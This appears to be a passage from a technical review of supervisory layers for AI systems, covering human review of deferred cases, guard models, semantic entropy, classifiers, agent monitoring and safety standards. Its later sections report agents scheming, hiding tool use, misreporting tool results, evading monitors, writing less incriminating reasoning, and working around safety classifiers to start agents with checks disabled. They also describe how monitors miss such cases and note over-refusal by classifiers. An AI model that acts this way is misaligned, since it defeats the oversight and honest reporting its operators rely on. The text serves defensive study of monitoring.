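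Experiments show that when a model defers a case to a person, the person's accuracy depends on what the display shows. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to decide whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had deferred. For a quarter of the images, the display gave no information about the model. For the rest, it showed that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

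People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The team suspects that the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without the notice.

Compared with showing people no information, showing them only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. The drop is a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Bondi and colleagues explain that the drop was larger than the gain because of how often people already agreed with the model. Without seeing its prediction, people gave the same answer as the model on 70% of the images it got right and 45% of those it got wrong, so the wrong predictions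 could change more answers.

The team chose the images so that the model was right on half of them, which may not match a real queue. They also doubt that the same results would hold for other tasks. Even so, individual volunteers were right on 96% of images in the data used to design the deferral rule, while the people in the experiment did only a little better than chance on the hard images that the model deferred. An engineer who relied on the 96% figure would greatly underestimate how often human reviewers would be wrong on deferred images.

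The mix of cases in the queue also affects how people classify them. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the images were smooth. Accuracy on smooth images was 79%, 72% and 62%, respectively, and people also did worse on non-smooth images when those were the majority. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced queue and about 65% with the other two, but this difference was not statistically significant.

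This is surprising, because research on visual search has found that people tend to miss rare things. In airport screening, for example, a long series of harmless bags makes it easier to overlook a weapon. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The team calls this evidence exploratory. The rarer class in this experiment also made up 10% of cases, so it is unclear what would happen in a queue where fewer than 2% of alarms are real. Telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven is an easy precaution.

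Giving people more information about a model's uncertainty does not reliably improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which confidence displays did not help, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) associates stronger over-reliance with harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Deferred cases are usually hard, so reviewers may be especially likely to over-rely on the model in these cases.

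It therefore seems best to tell reviewers that the model deferred and ask for their own answer before showing its prediction. Comparing their answers before and after they see the prediction would also reveal over-reliance and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists both among the measures researchers use. Showing a suspected cause could mislead reviewers in the same way as a prediction, for instance if the display names fog when the real cause is an attack. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Pesenti and colleagues tested the effect of showing a suspected cause.

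### Learning to defer

A fixed limit on uncertainty sends a reviewer the cases that are hard for the model, even if they are just as hard for the reviewer. Learning to defer instead trains the hand-over rule on the errors of both. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard objective. For an input x with the correct answer y, the model answers m(x) and the person answers h(x). The rule g(x) is the probability that the system uses the model's answer. Training tries to minimise the average of

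g(x) · 1[m(x) ≠ y] + (1 − g(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the model is wrong on inputs like x with probability e_m and the person with probability e_h, the expected loss is g·e_m + (1 − g)·e_h. It is smallest when the system always uses whichever of the two has the lower error probability. Standard training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, because it changes in jumps, so researchers use a smooth substitute.

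The table compares this rule with one that defers whenever the model's error probability exceeds 20%.

| Scan | Model's error | Doctor's error | Fixed 20% limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but unusual | 25% | 5% | Defer | Defer |
| Badly blurred | 40% | 45% | Defer | Use the model |
| Subtle sign of disease | 10% | 2% | Use the model | Defer |

The objective can include a penalty c for using the doctor's time, so that the system defers only if e_m − e_h exceeds c. If c equals a tenth of an error, the last scan would stay with the model. For the blurred scan, neither the model's answer nor the doctor's is good enough, and a new scan is the better choice, but a system that learns to defer can choose it only if engineers add that option.

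Deferral rules can also send reviewers a disproportionate share of rare cases, because models tend to be less confident about them. Pesenti and colleagues tested three rules on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Deferring each image may be sensible, but it changes the mix that the reviewer sees, and the team's galaxy experiment suggests that the mix can affect the reviewer's accuracy.

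A person's error rate also changes with workload. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Their system, FALCON, therefore bases each deferral decision on the number of cases already deferred as well as the current image. It models a person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling with fatigue. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. A hard case might therefore go to the person early in a session but stay with the model later.

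Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods for the same share of deferred cases. But the human errors came from simulated curves, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real fatigue, which may vary from day to day.

A more basic limitation of learning to defer in a supervisory layer is that its training examples, which need both a reviewer's answer and the correct one, usually come from familiar conditions. The model's and the reviewer's error rates on those examples may no longer apply after a shift or during an attack. The learned rule could decide whether the model or the reviewer handles each familiar input, while separate monitors for shift and attacks could overrule it.

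### When many systems ask for help at once

A hand-over rule usually treats each request separately, but one event can cause hundreds of requests. On 20 December 2025, a power outage turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

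Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

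This fits the reports of cars stopped at junctions, and Waymo admits that its own procedure contributed. But it gives no figures for requests, available staff or waiting times, so it is impossible to tell how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer rather than stuck in traffic.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute, and an average of 10 requests a minute arrive on a normal day. If the requests are independent, more than 20 would arrive in fewer than 0.2% of minutes, and the team looks large enough. If an outage raises the rate to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an operator.

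Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions with dark traffic signals "more decisively". Fewer requests to human operators should mean shorter waits, but people would also check fewer of the cars' decisions. An operator could instead make one decision for a whole area, such as letting every car treat dark signals there as four-way stops. That would clear the queue of requests quickly, but a wrong decision would affect every car in the area at once.

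Operators may also need to see how the cars affect one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have had to move certain cars first. Choosing the order is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. A shared map could show which cars to move first.

A fleet could keep waiting cars from blocking the streets by parking them once the expected wait for an operator passes a set limit, while they can still reach a safe place. Engineers can test this by simulating a fleet-wide outage with no more operators on duty than on an ordinary night and measuring the longest wait.

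## Supervisory layers for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies deploy these models as chatbots and agents that operate other software. Supervisory layers for language models serve the same purpose as those for cameras and controllers, but they lack much of what image monitors depend on.

### What changes with language

An OOD detector for runway images can use the runway detector's 6,410 training images as the reference set it needs. A language model learns from so much text that few requests are clearly unlike all of it, and outsiders often don't know what the text contained. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in post-training, a later stage that uses selected examples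 of requests and answers. On their definition, a situation missing from those examples can count as OOD even if the original text included something like it.

The outputs are also harder to score. An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model divides it among possible next tokens. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer in different tokens, so a low probability for one wording does not mean that the answer is uncertain. The safety metrics described earlier count an output as hazardous only if it is wrong, so they miss outputs that are dangerous because they are accurate, such as instructions for making a weapon.

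Attackers can write in ordinary language. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something its developer has tried to prevent. It may look much like a harmless request, and there is no clean original to compare it with and no limit ε on the size of a change. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's messages.

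### The parts of the layer

Most supervisory layers contain at least one guard model, a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Guard models are often smaller language models fine-tuned for this task.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. It can block a request before the model uses any computing time on it, but it may also block unsafe prompts that the model would have answered safely. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway. If it reads only the answer, it lacks context. For example, "use twice as much of the second one" could be advice about flour or about an explosive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

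An uncertainty signal and a guard model cannot replace each other because they detect different problems. An uncertainty signal helps detect factual errors, but it can miss harmful instructions because a language model can generate them with low uncertainty. A guard model trained on harmful content is unlikely to flag a false date in a history answer.

A decision rule turns these scores into an action. The layer can deliver the answer, refuse, ask the user a question, or escalate the case to a stronger classifier, another model or a human reviewer. Asking works well when a request is ambiguous, but an attacker can claim a harmless purpose. For harmful content, engineers can set two thresholds. For example, the layer could answer if the estimated probability of harm is below 0.2, refuse if it is above 0.9, and escalate anything in between.

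### Semantic entropy

The simplest uncertainty signal is the entropy of the model's probabilities for each next token. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model's weights are private, engineers can estimate this entropy with a separate open model. But token entropy also rises when the probabilities are split between two phrasings of the same fact.

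Semantic entropy measures disagreement about meaning instead. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported statements), describes the calculation:

1. The software puts the same question to the model K times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
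3. The share of answers in group k is pₖ = (number of answers in the group) / K.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1932. Of ten sampled answers, six mean 1932, three mean 1931 and one means 1934. The entropy is 1.30 bits. *HalluScan* divides this by the largest possible entropy for ten answers, log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, which gives a score of 0.39.

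| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| All mean 1932, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six mean 1932, three mean 1931, one means 1934 | 1.30 |
| Ten different years | 3.32 |
| All mean 1931 | 0 |

Entropy over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits in the first row, even though the model gives the same year every time. The grouping step removes this false alarm, but it can also separate answers that differ only in detail. "March 1932" implies "1932", but not the other way round, so the two would form separate groups.

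The last row shows the main weakness of semantic entropy. If the model has learned the wrong year and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a correct answer. Ensembles have the same problem when all members agree on a wrong label. Semantic entropy therefore detects only the hallucinations that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls confabulations, which are made-up answers that tend to change from one sample to the next.

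Long answers need a further step because they contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests each claim separately by checking whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supports it, contradicts it or does neither, then computing the entropy over those three groups. The entropy is zero if all 25 answers support the claim, but also if all 25 contradict it, in which case the claim is very likely a slip. Engineers who use this method should therefore also check which group is largest.

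Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, also group answers by meaning, but score them using the logits. As with images, logits retain information that softmax discards, so the score could still vary when every answer agrees. The score cannot help if the model's logits are as strong for an error as for a fact. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several detectors, but if they all rely on the model's own answers, a firmly learned error may pass them all. Comparing the answer with an outside source, such as a database, seems a better check for such errors.

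The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, plus up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents an estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Other researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, to provide a similar signal with less computation.

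### Guard models on unfamiliar failures

Guard models can also miss problems unlike those in their training data. Existing guard models have already trained on huge safety datasets, so researchers can't easily find failures that are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a limited set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

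The two sets on tool use cover failures in which the assistant either misrepresents its tools, for instance by reporting success after an error, or secretly uses one, for instance to email a user's data to a stranger. In the scheming set, the assistant plans in its written reasoning to cause harm without being detected. In the controlling set, it subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

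The team added two OOD detectors to the guard model. The first uses perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The team fine-tuned a model to predict safe training conversations and used its perplexity on each new conversation as the score. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a new conversation and its activations on safe training conversations.

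The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the unfamiliar failures did not influence this setting. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations each monitor caught using Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

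| Type of conversation | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Misrepresented tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
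| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

Adding both detectors raised the average by 7 percentage points and helped on every set except hidden tool use. The largest gains were almost 24 points on jailbreaks and 14 on scheming. The average includes the familiar conversations, on which the guard model already did well. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the average rose from 31% to 39%.

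Even the best monitor caught fewer than one in ten conversations with hidden tool use, and almost no insecure code. According to Feng and colleagues, perplexity fails on the tool sets because only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, and averaging over the whole text dilutes them. Flattering language, by contrast, runs through an entire answer. Compared with the guard model alone, the Mahalanobis distance helped most on conversations whose activations lay far from the line formed by familiar safe and unsafe conversations.

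An ensemble of five guard models caught slightly less than a single one because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. With Qwen2.5, another family of open models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors matched a 32-billion-parameter guard without them, at about 36%. With the largest Gemma model, however, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The team suspects that its training settings did not suit this model.

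The gain also depends on the threshold. When the team allowed only 0.5% false alarms, the average for the 9-billion-parameter model rose only slightly, from 33.7% to 35.5%. About 11 safe conversations determine this threshold, so the figures are uncertain.

The 1% limit covers only familiar safe conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, the team translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the last figure to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. But somebody first has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and until then nearly every user who writes in the missing language would trigger an alarm.

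The team tested a possibly simpler solution, training guard models on more varied data. They trained guards on the original data plus six of the seven failure types and tested them on the seventh. These guards caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% when the team pooled alarms from several guards that had each been trained on one extra type. For flattery, the two approaches caught almost equal shares, at 58% and 59%. More varied data helps with some new types of failure, but developers cannot assume it will help with all of them.

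### Classifiers in deployed models

For a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic's reports describe how the company reduced both refusals and computing costs.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented the first constitutional classifiers, one for a language model's inputs and one for its outputs. They are trained on synthetic examples based on a written constitution that lists what the model may and may not help with. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews deployed safeguards, these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

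Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives the extra computation each design needs, as a percentage of the computation separate classifiers need.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
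| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings come from running the expensive classifier on only a few exchanges. In the third design, the small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost is then 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. The fourth design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token, the probe computes

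p = σ(wᵀψ + b)

where ψ contains the model's internal activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which makes the average cost about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not block an answer. For escalated exchanges, it also combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The probe and classifier complement each other because their scores are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. But like the feature monitors described earlier, a probe works with only one model, so each new model needs its own.

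The team measured the 0.050% refusal rate in a trial run on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is far below the 0.38% in the first paper, but only a little below the 0.073% of the older design in the team's own comparison. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be even lower. Attackers who keep adapting their prompts can still get past such classifiers, although newer versions make this slower and harder.

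For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic extended the classifiers to cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Fewer than 5% of sessions had a request rerouted this way. That figure is not comparable with the 0.050% above, because a session can contain many queries and the classifiers cover a much wider range of requests.

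The averages hide large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because of refusals and fallbacks, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. An additional classifier introduced that month also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

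Anthropic later narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting its constitution, consulting experts and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. The report says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests but does not give a detection rate, so readers can't judge how much the change weakened protection.

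Users can also turn off automatic switching. According to Anthropic's help page, a blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It charges only in categories with few false alarms, since otherwise many harmless users would pay for the classifier's mistakes.

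At launch, Fable 5 applied one safeguard without notifying the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness for certain work on developing AI models, without switching models. A hidden restriction gives attackers less feedback, but an honest user may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. By September, the help page listed this work among the categories in which a request visibly stops or switches models.

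### Monitoring what agents do

An agent can cause harm through its actions, such as deleting files or sending data, even if everything it writes looks harmless. Monitors for agents therefore read the sequence of tool calls and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes how OpenAI used one of its own models to monitor its internal coding agents.

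OpenAI extended such monitoring to customers with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitoring covers all use of tools in the model's external deployment, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. In a separate safeguard, the company saves computing time by using small classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model assesses. *Exstill* notes that the slower model sometimes runs asynchronously. Users then don't have to wait, but a harmful answer may reach them before the check finishes.

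Alarm counts are hard to interpret when monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, weaker detection or both. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that behaviour improved.

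Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks, and starting other agents with those checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but the true rate may be higher because the monitor may miss some. To estimate how many it misses, engineers would need to insert known examples of misbehaviour into the monitored traffic and count how many the monitor flags.

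## Existing standards and what a standard for the whole layer would need

Companies that deploy supervisory layers mostly choose their own thresholds, attack tests and fallbacks. Several laws and standards cover parts of such a layer, but none of the main ones appears to set requirements for how the parts work together.

### The main documents and their legal force

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. The table gives the status of the main documents as of October 2026.

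| Document | Subject | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity | In force, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, from those dates |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 | No |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on AI in aviation | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed in August | No |
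| ED-324/ARP6983 | Developing aviation systems that use machine learning | Draft, due in December 2026 | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024, marked for revision | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and safety functions in any industry | Published in 2024 | No, information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in several parts | Draft | No |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft | Published | Voluntary |

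The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages (EASA, 2026). According to the National Law Review, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 108 of the act amends the EU's main aviation regulation, and EASA has to carry the act's requirements into aviation rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. Until aviation rules include them, the three articles do not directly bind the maker of a runway detector.

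Draft guidance can still affect a product. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project.

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly developing a standard, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the two organisations' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026.

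### What the documents require of a running system

TR 5469 comes closest to describing a whole supervisory layer. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, run-time checks for attacks, uncertainty measures such as ensembles and dropout, limits on outputs, and a switch to a simpler backup. It also warns that a monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to reach a safe state.

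But TR 5469 only provides information. It tells developers to consider which faults a monitor should detect, how those faults show up, how well different monitors perform and what the system should do after an alarm, but it sets no limits for any of these. It also treats a backup, a limit on the system's actions and redundant models as alternatives, any one of which can be enough. A developer could therefore follow its advice and still have no defence against attacks.

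The TS 22440 series may go further. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance on how security threats can affect safety, written jointly by experts in AI and in functional safety. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. Its comment period closed in April 2026.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, contains requirements, with sections on managing uncertainty, choosing metrics and thresholds, collecting data from cars in use, and reapproving a model after retraining. Its introduction explains that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. Developers instead have to build a safety argument for their own system.

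Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows what such an argument might contain for a stop-sign detector. The starting point is how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. After considering the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
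- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Engineers can test all three, but the requirements do not specify how to treat a frame that a monitor rejects. Hawkins mentions that the software may reject dark or noisy images and that this could trigger a safe state. If rejected frames count as missed signs, a layer that rejects 10% of frames cannot reach 95%, even if it is right on every frame it accepts. If they do not count, the layer could reach 95% by rejecting every difficult frame. A standard for the whole layer would have to settle this, for example by setting a separate limit on rejections.

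Aviation guidance focuses more on people. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, which describe two ways to oversee highly automated systems. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes over monitoring the AI. The paper reports that EASA intends both forms of oversight to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Delegated oversight resembles a supervisory layer and raises the question of how much of the human's role software may replace.

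ED-324 concentrates on development. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A supervisory layer, by contrast, accepts some of a model's outputs and rejects others. The first edition also excludes information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports.

The draft also limits how much depends on machine learning. Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. ED-324 covers only level C and below, and only models that stop learning before deployment. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will initially apply a similar limit. A detector that guides an aircraft to the runway would probably need a higher level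 than C unless other equipment checked its position.

ASTM F3269 covers switching to a fallback as part of run-time assurance, which is essentially the Simplex design. The standard applies to complex aircraft functions in general, so it does not provide methods for detecting unfamiliar images or adversarial inputs.

The three articles of the AI Act are broader but less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them, and are made aware of the risk of over-reliance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to. It mentions backup plans only as one possible way to achieve robustness.

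Harmonised standards should eventually set out the technical details of what these articles require. Once the EU has officially listed such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for this work and treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects.

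The next table compares the documents by function. It omits ASTM F3269, which mainly concerns fallbacks, and TS 22440, whose content may still change. "Discussed" means a document provides information but no requirement.

| Document | Uncertainty | Shift | Attacks | Fallback | Operator | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 15 | Accuracy only | Partly | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes |
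| EASA's proposals | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ED-324 draft | Development only | Development only | Outside scope | Not its focus | Outside scope | Not its focus |
| PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes | Not in its stated scope | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| TR 5469 | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed | Briefly | Briefly |

A "yes" means only that the document addresses the function. For example, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect and manage data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This question covers much of what a supervisory layer does, but it includes no criterion for judging whether an answer is good enough.

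None of these documents appears to specify how to merge the monitors' signals, choose between fallbacks when monitors disagree, or test the combined system. ISO/IEC has also begun separate projects on uncertainty quantification and human oversight, which could improve individual columns of the table without connecting them.

### Accidental faults and intelligent attackers

The gap between the columns partly reflects a long-standing division between safety and security standards. Safety engineers try to prevent harm from faults, mistakes and difficult conditions, which do not adapt to the defence, while security engineers assume an opponent who studies the defence and looks for its weakest point.

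Separate car standards cover different sources of failure. According to Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and errors in conventional software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a sensor performing badly in certain weather. PAS 8800 adds weaknesses specific to AI, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a car's electronics.

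A sticker that hides a stop sign from a camera does not fit this division neatly. Nothing in the car is faulty, and nobody has broken into its computers. If snow covered the same part of the sign, safety engineers would count it as a difficult condition and estimate how often it happens. They cannot estimate the frequency of stickers this way, because somebody who learns that one works may put it on a hundred signs.

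For the same reason, a million safe miles reassure a safety engineer more than a security engineer, and a newly published attack can immediately invalidate last year's test results.

Updates cause a more practical conflict. Safety approval applies to a fixed version of the software, and any change may require new tests, but security teams want to fix a known weakness as soon as possible. If approving the fix takes three months, an attacker can exploit a published weakness until then. Each requirement is reasonable in its own field, but a supervisory layer has to meet both.

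A safety standard may accept a controlled stop as the correct response to any doubt, but a security engineer may see the same stop as a vulnerability if an attacker can trigger it at will.

TR 5469 begins to join the two views. It advises developers to evaluate how attacks would affect safety before they choose defences, and to consider who the attackers and victims could be. If an attack could harm only the people able to carry it out, it may be reasonable to omit protection. This exception might apply to a machine that only its owner can approach, but not to a runway detector, because someone on the ground could endanger everyone on board the aircraft.

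### Requirements that engineers could already test

A standard for the whole layer needs requirements that two independent testers would judge the same way. The table gives a possible requirement for each part. The numbers are illustrative, and each industry would have to choose its own.

| Part of the standard | Measurable today? | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Yes | Two engineers classify the same 1,000 logged cases and agree on at least 950 |
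| Message format | Yes | The decision unit treats a monitor as failed after 200 milliseconds without a valid message |
| Threat model | Partly | The developer states what an attacker can know, observe and alter |
| Calibration | Yes | A monitor flags at most 38 of 1,000 independent normal images |
| Expiry of calibration | Partly | Calibration lapses after a change of model or sensor, or a confirmed drift alarm |
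| Attack tests | Partly | An independent team with full knowledge attacks the whole layer for at least 30 working days |
| System-level metrics | Yes | Residual hazard and availability cost stay below limits for the application |
| Independence | Partly | At least one monitor uses a sensor that the model does not use |
| Fallback | Yes | The fallback succeeds in 299 consecutive independent trials |
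| Operator workload | Partly | The average stays at or below 12 alarms an hour |
| Re-approval after updates | Partly | The system refuses to start with an unapproved combination of model, monitors and thresholds |

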